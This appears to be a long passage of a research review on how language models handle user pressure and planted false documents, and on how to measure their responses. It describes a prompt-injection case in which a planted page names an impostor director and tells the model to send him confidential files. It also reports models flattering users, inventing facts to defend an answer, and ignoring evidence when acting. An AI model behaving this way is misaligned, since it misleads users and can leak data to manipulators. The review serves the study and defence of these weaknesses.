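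A model can also change its answer for different reasons. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reserves the term "true sycophancy" for a model that answers correctly and then gives in. A model that starts with a wrong answer and changes it under pressure also lacks knowledge, so making it more resistant would only preserve its mistake. This distinction matters for the climate study because the models had less knowledge in some languages. Their scores averaged 88.6 percent in English and 78.3 percent in Swahili.

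A correct answer may be a lucky guess, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly twice, the second time with the answer options swapped. In all three models tested, wrong opinions changed these answers more often when stated over several rounds than in a single round.

### When a user argues

An argument can deserve more weight than an objection, because it may contain a point the model had not considered or a claim it can check. But it may also contain invented facts, and a language model can produce any number of such arguments.

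Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, had GPT-4 write arguments for wrong answers to simple factual questions. One argument was that the whale in the Bible swallowed Noah, not Jonah, because the only whale large enough had died out by Jonah's time. The researchers tested five models, each only on questions it had answered correctly. Each conversation opened with the false claim, followed by up to three more messages that repeated it or argued for it. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again, leaving this exchange out of the conversation. They relied on these answers rather than the model's replies to the arguments, because models often agreed just to please the user.

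By the end, GPT-4 had adopted the false answer in 20.7 percent of cases, ChatGPT in 50.1 percent and Llama-2-7B in 78.2 percent. GPT-4 was nearly immune to plain repetition but less so to arguments. Appeals to logic and evidence worked best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and claimed credentials worked best in the other 5.

These models are now three years old, but the result shows why resistance is hard to get right. We want a model to respond to logic and evidence. The argument about the whale fails because its facts are invented and because they are irrelevant to what the Bible says, which is the question. A model can reject the argument for either reason without becoming less open to argument in general.

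Newer models still judge arguments differently from people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the poster and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

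The models made about the same number of mistakes, but GLM-4.7 erred mostly by rejecting replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite erred mostly by accepting replies that had not. All eight models became more resistant when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge as outside observers. The table shows the effect on Gemini.

| Gemini's role | Accepted an unpersuasive reply | Rejected a persuasive reply | All errors |
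|---|---|---|---|
| The poster | 37.6% | 8.0% | 45.6% |
| An observer | 8.6% | 38.2% | 46.8% |

The change of role made Gemini much harder to persuade but no better at telling the replies apart. An instruction to stay detached could have the same effect on a model that faces a manipulator, making it resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as claimed expertise, when these appeared alongside other appeals. Replies that combined credibility with emotion persuaded models 49.1 percent of the time and people 42.9 percent. Purely emotional replies persuaded models 24.3 percent of the time and people 41.7 percent, though there were only about 60 such replies. People change their minds for bad reasons too, so the posters are not a standard of correctness, and most of the posts concerned values or policies, not facts.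 Still, a model usually can't verify claimed expertise, so trusting it is a weakness.

Emotional appeals can get a model to agree with a false claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it when the user made it a matter of personal trust. The paper calls a belief central to the extent that other beliefs depend on it, as navigation, time zones and astronomy depend on the Earth's shape. By that standard, the model's agreement alone doesn't show that it gave up a central belief. The user could have tested this by asking why Tokyo and London have different times. If the model still used a round Earth to explain the difference, it had probably agreed only to please the user.

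### When someone plants false documents

Planted pages can manipulate a model just by appearing in its search results and looking like the best answer to the question, without having to argue it out of a belief.

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one paragraph for each side, told them to answer using only that text, and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each paragraph.

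A paragraph's relevance to the question had the most effect on whether the models sided with it. Adding a line that said the paragraph was about the question made them side with it substantially more often. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people take as signs of quality, made little difference or even made the models less likely to side with it. The models also could not reliably report their own preferences. When Wan and colleagues asked them to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5, the ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs they sided with.

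The paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little basis for judging who had published them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) supplied this information and found that 13 models shared a consistent ranking of sources. This is an improvement on judging by relevance alone, though the models were also newer. But repeating a claim from low-ranked sources could reverse a model's preference. The models apparently treated more text as more evidence, as in Sun and colleagues' earlier test, which lengthened a passage by repeating it.

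That is the opposite of what should happen under the manipulator calculation, in which ten extra copies from one person add nothing. *Whose Facts Win?* also describes a method that reduces the effect of repetition while preserving the model's ranking of sources. The experiment used made-up facts to exclude the influence of training, so it doesn't show how much repetition it takes to make a model give up a firm belief about a real museum.

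A model can resist false documents without rejecting more true ones. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus accepted false documents half as often as GPT-4o, while both accepted true ones about equally often.

### The cost of training a model to hold firm

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared training models only to resist wrong answers, training them only to accept right ones, and training them to do both (persuasion-balanced training).

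To produce examples, they had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the speaker wrote several alternative replies. Some argued from logic, emotion or credibility, while others were written with instructions to be accepting or resistant. The conversation therefore branched like a tree, and the researchers could compare what followed from each reply. They scored the replies as follows:

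score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly after it

A reply that only expresses disagreement gets no point itself, but it scores well if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. Examples of resistance were more common, so for the balanced version they discarded some to make both kinds equally common.

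In the main test, half the conversations were designed to talk a model out of a right answer and half to correct a wrong one. The table shows how often two Llama 3.1 models ended with the right answer.

| Training | 8B: kept a right answer | 8B: accepted a correction | 70B: kept a right answer | 70B: accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
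| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resistance training doubled the smaller model's success at keeping right answers but cut its acceptance of true corrections by two thirds. Training a model to hold firm can also teach it to explain away good evidence. In one conversation, a model trained this way insisted that only Geoff Hurst had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When told that Martin Peters had also scored, it made up a claim that his goal was really an own goal by a German player.

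The larger model's results with resistance training are harder to interpret because they varied widely between training runs, and in some runs the model stopped answering questions altogether. The smaller model's results are clearer evidence of the trade-off.

Based on the figures in the table, the smaller model does better with resistance training than with no training only if fewer than about 41 percent of challenges are true corrections. A public chatbot that faces many manipulators might meet that condition, but an assistant for the museum's own staff probably wouldn't. Balanced training did better than both resistance training and no training, whatever the share of true corrections.

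A test that contains only false claims would not reveal this drawback. On the questions from Xu, Lin and colleagues, the 70B model adopted misinformation 60.8 percent of the time before either kind of training. Resistance training reduced this to 15.1 percent and balanced training to 22.7 percent, so resistance training looks best on this measure. In a trivia test, replying "I don't think so. Are you sure?" lowered the original model's accuracy from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. The accuracy of the model trained to resist barely changed, but it started at only 43.9 percent. With balanced training, accuracy went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent.

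Balanced training also helped when models worked together. When a 70B model without this training discussed questions with a weaker 8B model, the team's accuracy fell by 8.7 points if the 70B model answered first, because it was then the first to receive a competing answer. Balanced training of the 70B model largely removed this effect.

### What the balanced model learned

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict whether the 8B model would switch answers about 96 percent of the time, using the probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. Deciding this way is a good defense against bluster, and it resembles the comparison that Bayes' rule requires.

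However, it covers only half of that comparison. Both probabilities reflect what the model finds plausible, largely from training, and seem to depend little on the quality of the new evidence. This works for trivia, where the model often half remembers the right answer. But if Reyes became director after the training cutoff, the model may find his name very implausible no matter how good the evidence for him is. A model that switches only to answers it finds plausible would then resist most where its memory is out of date. The study didn't test this, and its trivia questions had fixed reference answers, so it gives little reassurance about such cases.

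The researchers also point out that they can observe only a model's answers. A model that accepts a correction may have changed its answer for the rest of the conversation or may just be agreeing with the other speaker.

### Later attempts at balance

Testing models with both misleading and corrective persuasion has since become more common. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, does this on questions of knowledge and safety. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o correctly answered only 27.32 percent of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

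*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) extends the idea of balance from conversations to retrieved documents. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer correctly from memory when it has no documents, use documents when they are good, and fall back on a correct memory when they mislead. Rewarding only the last goal would encourage a model to ignore documents altogether.

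*ReCon* (2026) first tests what the model already knows by asking each question without documents, then chooses documents according to whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the training example includes one document that supports the correct answer and may include up to three that contradict it. Both steps have to be repeated for each model, because an example that corrects one model's memory may agree with another's.

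The design has two weaknesses for a case like the museum. First, the correct answer is always available, either in the model's memory or in a document, so the model is never trained to recognize when both are wrong. Second, some of the contradicting documents, taken from Su and colleagues' collection, differ from the correct document in their dates. *ReCon* treats these as conflicting evidence, which could teach a model to distrust a page because it reports more recent information. Training examples in which the later document is right would help prevent this.

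Training against user pressure has produced smaller gains in at least one case. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without pressure, such as a mention that the user's physics teacher believes the wrong answer. When the pressure came from an authority's view, reinforcement learning raised the consistency of Llama 3.1's answers from 96.1 to 97.8 percent on factual questions and from 92.1 to 95.4 percent on questions of opinion. The untrained model was already consistent, which left little room for improvement. When the user was emotionally invested in an opinion, the untrained model did slightly better. Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

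No single defense against persuasion seems to work for every model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested such defenses in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* and concluded that they have substantial limits that vary by model. A developer therefore has to test a defense on the model that will use it, with true corrections as well as false claims.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contained much the same rule, under which quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default.

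This rule protects a model against hidden commands, but only partly against false beliefs. Suppose a planted page names Tomas Reyes as the museum's director and includes an instruction to send him all confidential files. A model that follows the rule will not send the files on the page's instruction alone. But the claim that Reyes is the director is already information, and the rule doesn't determine whether it is true. If the model believes the claim and a user later asks it to send the files to the director, it will send them to Reyes.

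The developers' documents give more general guidance. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to match its trust in a channel to how secure that channel is against tampering. By this standard, a page that anyone can edit deserves less trust than a database that only the museum can change. The Model Spec addresses user pressure more directly. It says that the model should not change its position merely to agree with the user, and that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

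These aims are sensible, and they allow a model to change its answer when a user gives a good reason. But the climate study suggests that leading models in general fall well short of them, since most of the changed answers in that study came after disagreement alone. Neither company's rules give a formula for how much evidence should change an answer, so the model still has to judge each case.

### When to resist more, and when less

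A model should be harder to convince when the source would gain from a false belief. Most sources gain something when people believe them. A museum, for example, wants visitors to know who runs it, but it gains nothing by naming the wrong director. An impostor who wants confidential files does gain from that false claim. The model should therefore consider whether the source would have made the same claim even if the claim were false.

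A model should become more resistant when a user repeats a claim instead of supporting it. A user who insists for the fifth time that Reyes is the director has given almost no more evidence than the first time. If the user then pastes in a dated announcement of Reyes's appointment, the model should assess it as it would have at the start of the conversation. Otherwise, a model that has learned to resist nagging may reject the one message that contains a good reason.

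A model needs more evidence before taking an irreversible action, but the stakes don't make the claim less likely to be true. After reading on two independent pages that Reyes is the director, the model can name him in an answer and still ask for confirmation before sending him confidential files. A model that confuses whether to believe a claim with whether to act on it might deny that Reyes is the director just because someone wants it to act on that fact.

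A model should resist a claim less when independent sources support it, if it has more than the sources' own word that they are independent. A user can easily claim to have heard the news from several colleagues. Better signs of independence are that the sources give different details, appeared for different reasons, or come from organizations unlikely to cooperate in a deception.

When a claim is easy to check, the model should look it up instead of arguing, which makes it less important to judge the user's honesty. When Gemini 3 mistook true news for trickery, turning on its search tool settled the question faster than trying to persuade it. A source that discourages checking, for example by insisting that there is no time, deserves more suspicion.

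Finally, a model should be easier to persuade about facts that are likely to have changed since its training, such as who directs a museum. A competent impostor would exploit this by claiming a recent appointment. The model can immediately concede that its information may be out of date, but it should still confirm Reyes's appointment with the museum before sending him anything confidential.

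## How can each response be measured?

Most experiments so far record only which answer a model gives. Six of the eight responses can produce the answer "Lind," so telling them apart requires follow-up questions and rules for interpreting the replies. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately, but nobody appears to have combined them to measure all eight responses.

### Building the test

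The combined test has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times, in new conversations and in different words. Keep the questions that it always answers the same way, and sort them by whether its answer is true or false.
2. Give the model a document that contradicts its answer. The document should be true if the model's belief is false, and false if the belief is true.
3. Ask the question again, and save both the answer and any written reasoning.
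4. In separate copies of the conversation, ask whether the document is accurate, why it gives the name it does, what follows from it, and what the model would answer if the user withdrew it.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with seven models, replacing the documents with a user's objections. It applied the same kinds of pressure whether the user was right or wrong. It also included a neutral request to double-check, since models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. A test with documents needs an equivalent, such as a page about the museum's café that doesn't mention the director.

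The true and false documents should match in length, style and detail. If the false ones are clumsier, a model can do well just by spotting bad writing. Researchers also need to control the source's reliability. They could tell the model that a directory is right about 80 percent of museum directors, and make this true of the directory's pages in the test, including some that agree with the model. Bayes' rule then gives the answer an ideal reasoner would choose.

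It also helps to check that each supposedly false document contains the false claim. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports 418 cases in which the software was supposed to alter the text but found nothing to change. Models made errors in 0.4 percent of these cases, compared with 72 percent when the software had altered three passages. Counting the unaltered cases as attacks would have made the models look more resistant than they were.

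A model has no trained belief about an invented museum, so a test of contradicted beliefs needs either real facts or beliefs that researchers have trained into the model, as Slocum and colleagues did with generated documents. Real facts are closer to ordinary use, but training in the beliefs gives researchers more control over how firmly the model holds them.

Chinn and Brewer used similar follow-up questions in their 1993 experiment. Students rated how valid the data were and how inconsistent they would be with the meteor theory if they were valid. A low validity rating meant the student rejected the data, and a low inconsistency rating meant the student reinterpreted them. Neither rating alone reliably predicted how much a student's belief changed (the correlations were −0.24 and −0.27), but their product did (−0.46). Asking a model only whether the page is accurate would therefore miss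 cases where it accepts the page but explains it away.

### From replies to responses

The table shows the replies that would identify each response in the museum example.

| Response | Who directs the museum? | Is the page accurate? | Why does it name Reyes? | Who signs letters as director? | Answer if the page is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Lind, with no mention of the page | Any reply | Any reply | Lind | Lind |
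| Rejection | Lind | No | A mistake or a forgery | Lind | Lind |
| Professed uncertainty | Lind, or no answer | Can't tell | Can't tell | Lind, or no answer | Lind |
| Exclusion | Lind | Yes, or can't tell | It describes another museum, or a novel | Lind | Lind |
| Abeyance | Lind | Yes | No explanation yet | Lind | Lind |
| Reinterpretation | Lind | Yes | He manages daily business under Lind | Lind | Lind |
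| Peripheral change | Lind and Reyes | Yes | They share the job | Either or both | Lind alone |
| Theory change | Reyes | Yes | He succeeded Lind | Reyes | Lind |

Researchers have to check for ignoring before they ask the follow-up questions, because a model that overlooked the page may come up with a reason to reject it when asked about it. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can also check the persuasion score. If the page made "Lind" less probable, the page affected the model even though the reply doesn't mention it.

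Removing the page mainly helps confirm the last two responses. A model that answers "Reyes" because of the page should go back to "Lind" without it. The first step of the test recorded the model's answer without the page, so researchers can compare that answer with what the model predicts it would say. If it predicts "Reyes," it is wrong about how much the page influenced it.

Some replies fit no row and need their own codes. A model that answers "Reyes" but calls the page inaccurate is complying with the user. One that answers "Reyes" but has Lind sign the letters may only have copied the name. Third names, unexplained refusals and Lavinda's silent fix also fall outside the eight responses. Other replies fit two rows, so coders should be able to assign more than one response. People's responses can overlap too. Of the 32 students who strongly believed the meteor theory in 1993, 28 rejected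 the data, reinterpreted them or did both.

### Coding the reasoning and the answer separately

A single code for the whole reply would hide any disagreement between the model's reasoning and its answer, as these four invented runs illustrate.

| Reasoning | Answer | Code for the reasoning | Code for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page is probably forged | "Lind. The page looks unreliable." | Rejection | Rejection |
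| The page is probably forged, but the user seems to trust it | "Reyes" | Rejection | Theory change |
| Reyes has probably taken over since the training cutoff | "Lind" | Theory change | Ignoring |
| Doesn't mention the page | "Lind" | Ignoring | Ignoring |

The follow-up questions help interpret the second run. If the model also has Lind sign the letters, it gave the answer the user wanted without changing its belief. In the third run, the model behaves like the agent that ruled out a chemical compound and then submitted it anyway.

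Coding only whether a model finally accepts or rejects a problem can miss objections stated in its reply. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received 20 beam problems whose data could not all be true. Even when the problems stated their assumptions explicitly, it rejected only 5 of them, but in 13 of the 15 it accepted, its reply said that the situation was infeasible.

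Coders also need a strict rule for what counts as noticing. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives credit only if the model identifies the flaw that the researchers planted. By that standard, a model that calls an outdated museum page a forgery has rejected the page without noticing that it is outdated.

### Correction, corruption and two ways to be wrong

For many purposes, it is enough to know a model's correction rate (how often a true document replaces a false belief) and its corruption rate (how often a false document replaces a true one). A good model has a high correction rate and a low corruption rate.

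Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, turns these two rates into two other numbers:

*d′* = z(correction rate) − z(corruption rate)

*c* = −[z(correction rate) + z(corruption rate)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how much more the model follows true documents than false ones. Bias, *c*, measures its overall tendency not to follow documents, whether true or false. It is negative for a model that tends to follow documents and positive for one that tends to stick with its trained beliefs.

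Here are two invented models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 90% | 50% |
| Corruption rate | 60% | 20% |
| Correct answers, if half the documents are true | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.77 | +0.42 |

The models have the same accuracy, but X is credulous and Y is stubborn. The Belief-R score also averages two accuracies, so it would not distinguish them either. Which model is better depends on how often the contradicting documents are true. If four out of five are true, X gets 80 percent right and Y gets 56 percent. If only one in five is true, X gets 50 percent right and Y gets 74 percent.

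Real models can differ in this way too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of whether models use a software tool only when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 65 and 64 percent, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

With 100 true and 100 false documents per model, the difference in *c* between X and Y would be clear, but the difference of 0.19 in *d′* could easily be due to chance. It would take about 900 of each to make the difference in *d′* statistically reliable. If a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, z is infinite, so researchers often add half a case to the count and one to the total. A model that accepted none of 50 false documents would then have a corruption rate of about 1 percent.

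A positive *d′* also doesn't prove that a model can judge documents. The correction rate comes from questions where the model's belief was false, and it may hold those beliefs less firmly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* reports that models gave in to users more often when their original answer was wrong. A model that yielded whenever it was unsure would therefore have a positive *d′* without assessing the documents. To check for this, researchers can use two documents for each false belief, one with the true answer and one with a different wrong answer. If the model follows both equally often, it isn't telling them apart.

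Sensitivity also depends on what the model can check. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), agents that had kept the original source reached the true total in nearly every trial, whether the correction they received was true or false, while agents that had kept only an incomplete summary never did. Researchers should therefore report whether the model had a search tool or records to consult.

Bias depends heavily on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more likely to give a particular answer. In the 14 comparisons where both measures had room to change, bias (*c*) changed reliably in all 14 and discriminability (*d′*) in only 3. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests. A developer who adds "be skeptical of documents" to the prompt may therefore get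 a model that rejects documents more often but is no better at telling true ones from false ones.

Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only if re-examining it or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave in, and it made only one of them better at distinguishing corrections from manipulation. Only the GPT-6 models distinguished the two well. When a user cited a source that the models couldn't look up, five gave in more readily and four became worse at telling corrections from manipulation.

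In a second study, models acted as customer-service agents that could change an account only after verifying the user. Five models never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. A test should therefore include both questions and actions, such as sending a file to the new director.

### When following a false document is reasonable

A model can follow a false document without making a reasoning mistake. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a message meant to pressure a model may contain valid evidence, so changing the answer can be rational. In the earlier calculation, two independent pages made Reyes 90 percent likely. A model that followed them would have judged well even if both pages turned out to be wrong.

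Bias (*c*) can't show whether a model is too credulous in this sense, because a *c* of zero only means the model rejects true documents as often as it accepts false ones. Dong and colleagues used a better standard for their questions about tools. They calculated a score for the evidence in each question, with zero as the boundary between "no" and "yes," and found the score at which each model's answer switched.

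The museum test could be scored by the logarithm of the odds on Reyes over Lind. With one page, the score is −1.4 if the model's memory is 95 percent reliable and 1.1 if it is 60 percent reliable. With two independent pages and the 95 percent reliable memory, the score is 2.3. An ideal reasoner switches to Reyes at zero, so a model that switches only at 2 is too stubborn, and one that switches at −2 is too credulous. This measure requires good estimates of how reliable the source and the memory are.

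Dong and colleagues also reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. For 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No." The question "Is the page accurate?" should also be reversed in half the copies, to ask whether the page is wrong.

### What can spoil the results

When a test uses artificial documents, a model may notice signs of editing that have nothing to do with the claim. While Zhang and Li were developing their biology test, an agent discovered from a file name inside a compressed file that they had swapped some data. They then ran every file, including the unaltered ones, through the same program to remove such clues. For the museum test, researchers could ask people or separate models to guess which pages are fabricated. Where enough exist, real pages published after the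 training cutoff are better than fabricated ones.

A model that recognizes a page as test material has a good reason to reject it. If the true and false pages look equally artificial, this suspicion should mostly make the model appear more stubborn and have little effect on its *d′*. Coders should mark any reasoning that mentions a test, and researchers should report the results with and without those runs. Some models may suspect a test without writing it down, so these steps only reduce the problem.

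If a page names Reyes as the museum's director and the user asks what the page says, "Reyes" is correct even if the page is false. The main question should be about the world, such as "Who directs the museum now?" A second version should ask what the page says. If a model gets the second question wrong, answering the main question with its trained belief, "Lind", is weak evidence of resistance.

Whether a model corrects a falsehood also depends on the task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) used 300 false premises and found that models which reliably corrected a falsehood when asked about it directly often did not correct it during a routine task. Results from direct questions may therefore not hold when the user asks for something else, such as help drafting a letter.

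**Reasoning that doesn't reflect the cause.** Suppose a model writes that it rejected the page because the page has no date. Researchers can add a date and rerun the test. If the model now accepts the page, the missing date probably mattered. If it still rejects the page and gives the missing author as its reason instead, the missing date probably didn't cause the first rejection.

Basta and colleagues checked models' explanations against the conversation. An explanation conflicts with the transcript if the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user but explains the change only by saying it found an error in its own reasoning. People also give unreliable explanations, and *Please explain your response*, a guide to coding written answers, treats invented explanations as a common concern.

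Facts can change after researchers build the test. If one museum director in eight leaves each year, the answer key will be wrong for about 25 of 200 questions after a year. Researchers should record when they verified each fact and check the fact again before each run. They also need to repeat the first step for every new model, which may have learned about changes that older models missed.

### Can a language model do the coding?

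A full test could produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to code. Language models can code them cheaply, but they may recognize a familiar case instead of judging it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an October 2026 test in which a model picked out reinterpretations in 87 percent of trials with the real names, but performed at chance without them. It scored 53 percent when the statistics were removed too, so missing information was not the main problem. It still got the Einstein relativity case right every time, probably because it recognized the algebra.

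That test is only indirect evidence about coding the eight responses. It used "reinterpretation" for a way of revising a theory, whereas Chinn and Brewer use the word for a response that leaves the theory unchanged. An AI coder could confuse the two meanings, so its instructions should define each response and include examples of borderline cases.

The coder's own beliefs can also bias the scores. Zhang and Li's Claude judge, which had the original answer key, usually gave lower scores to agents that followed the reversed evidence, and a GPT judge did the same. Two AI coders from different companies can therefore agree and both be wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the names with codes, hiding which document is true, and having one copy of the coder read the reasoning and another read the answer.

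The most important check on AI-assigned labels is whether they agree with people's. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* used two AI coders, who didn't see each other's labels, and a third AI to settle disagreements. No human expert validated the labels, and the paper treats them as exploratory.

For the museum test, two people should first code the same few hundred replies independently. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

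kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two human coders each label 80 percent of the replies as theory change and 20 percent as rejection, and they agree on 85 percent of the replies. They would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.53. The AI coder should agree with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other.

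Researchers should check rare responses separately. If abeyance makes up 2 percent of replies, a coder that never uses the label will still be right about abeyance 98 percent of the time. The sample should include extra replies that might be abeyance or exclusion. Kappa can also be too high if researchers repeatedly revise the categories and retest them on the same replies, so the final check should use new replies.

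### Making agents record their beliefs

Coders have less to infer if an agent records its beliefs as it works. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires this. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence and a reason. If the agent doesn't certify a computed result as trustworthy, the result stays in the log but doesn't change the probability. Nobody can delete log entries. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 80 percent or above, and as refuted only if it is 20 percent or below.

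In the museum example, an ideal agent would start with 95 percent confidence in Lind. After the first page it would record 78 percent, too low to mark the belief as supported. After a second, independent page it would record 9 percent and could mark the belief as refuted. If the agent recorded a page but refused to certify it, that would be an open rejection, and a reader could see the reason. An overlooked page would have no entry, so researchers could find ignored pages by comparing the log with the list of pages the agent opened.

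Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about crystal structures, with three runs for each kind of agent in the main comparison. Agents without the protocol spent 83 percent of their classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Agents using the protocol changed a belief in the step after recording evidence 78 percent of the time. Part of this difference comes from the protocol itself, which gives agents a tool for updating beliefs and counts each use.

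The log also depends on the agent's honesty and judgment, because the agent chooses the probabilities and decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Across three research questions, no hypothesis that started above 70 percent was refuted. These hypotheses may all have deserved their high starting probabilities, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest an independent auditor for the evidence. Comparing the log with what the agent does would also make sense, since Mythos 5 accepted evidence when asked about it but disregarded it when acting.

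A log can also spread a mistake if other agents rely on it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), models whose only source was a shared memory repeated a false entry 97 to 99 percent of the time when nothing in the memory contradicted it. With one true entry beside it, they gave the false answer alone 15 percent of the time, and 42 percent of the time when there were three or more false entries. A belief log should therefore keep the evidence against each belief next to the belief, and count entries that share an origin as one.
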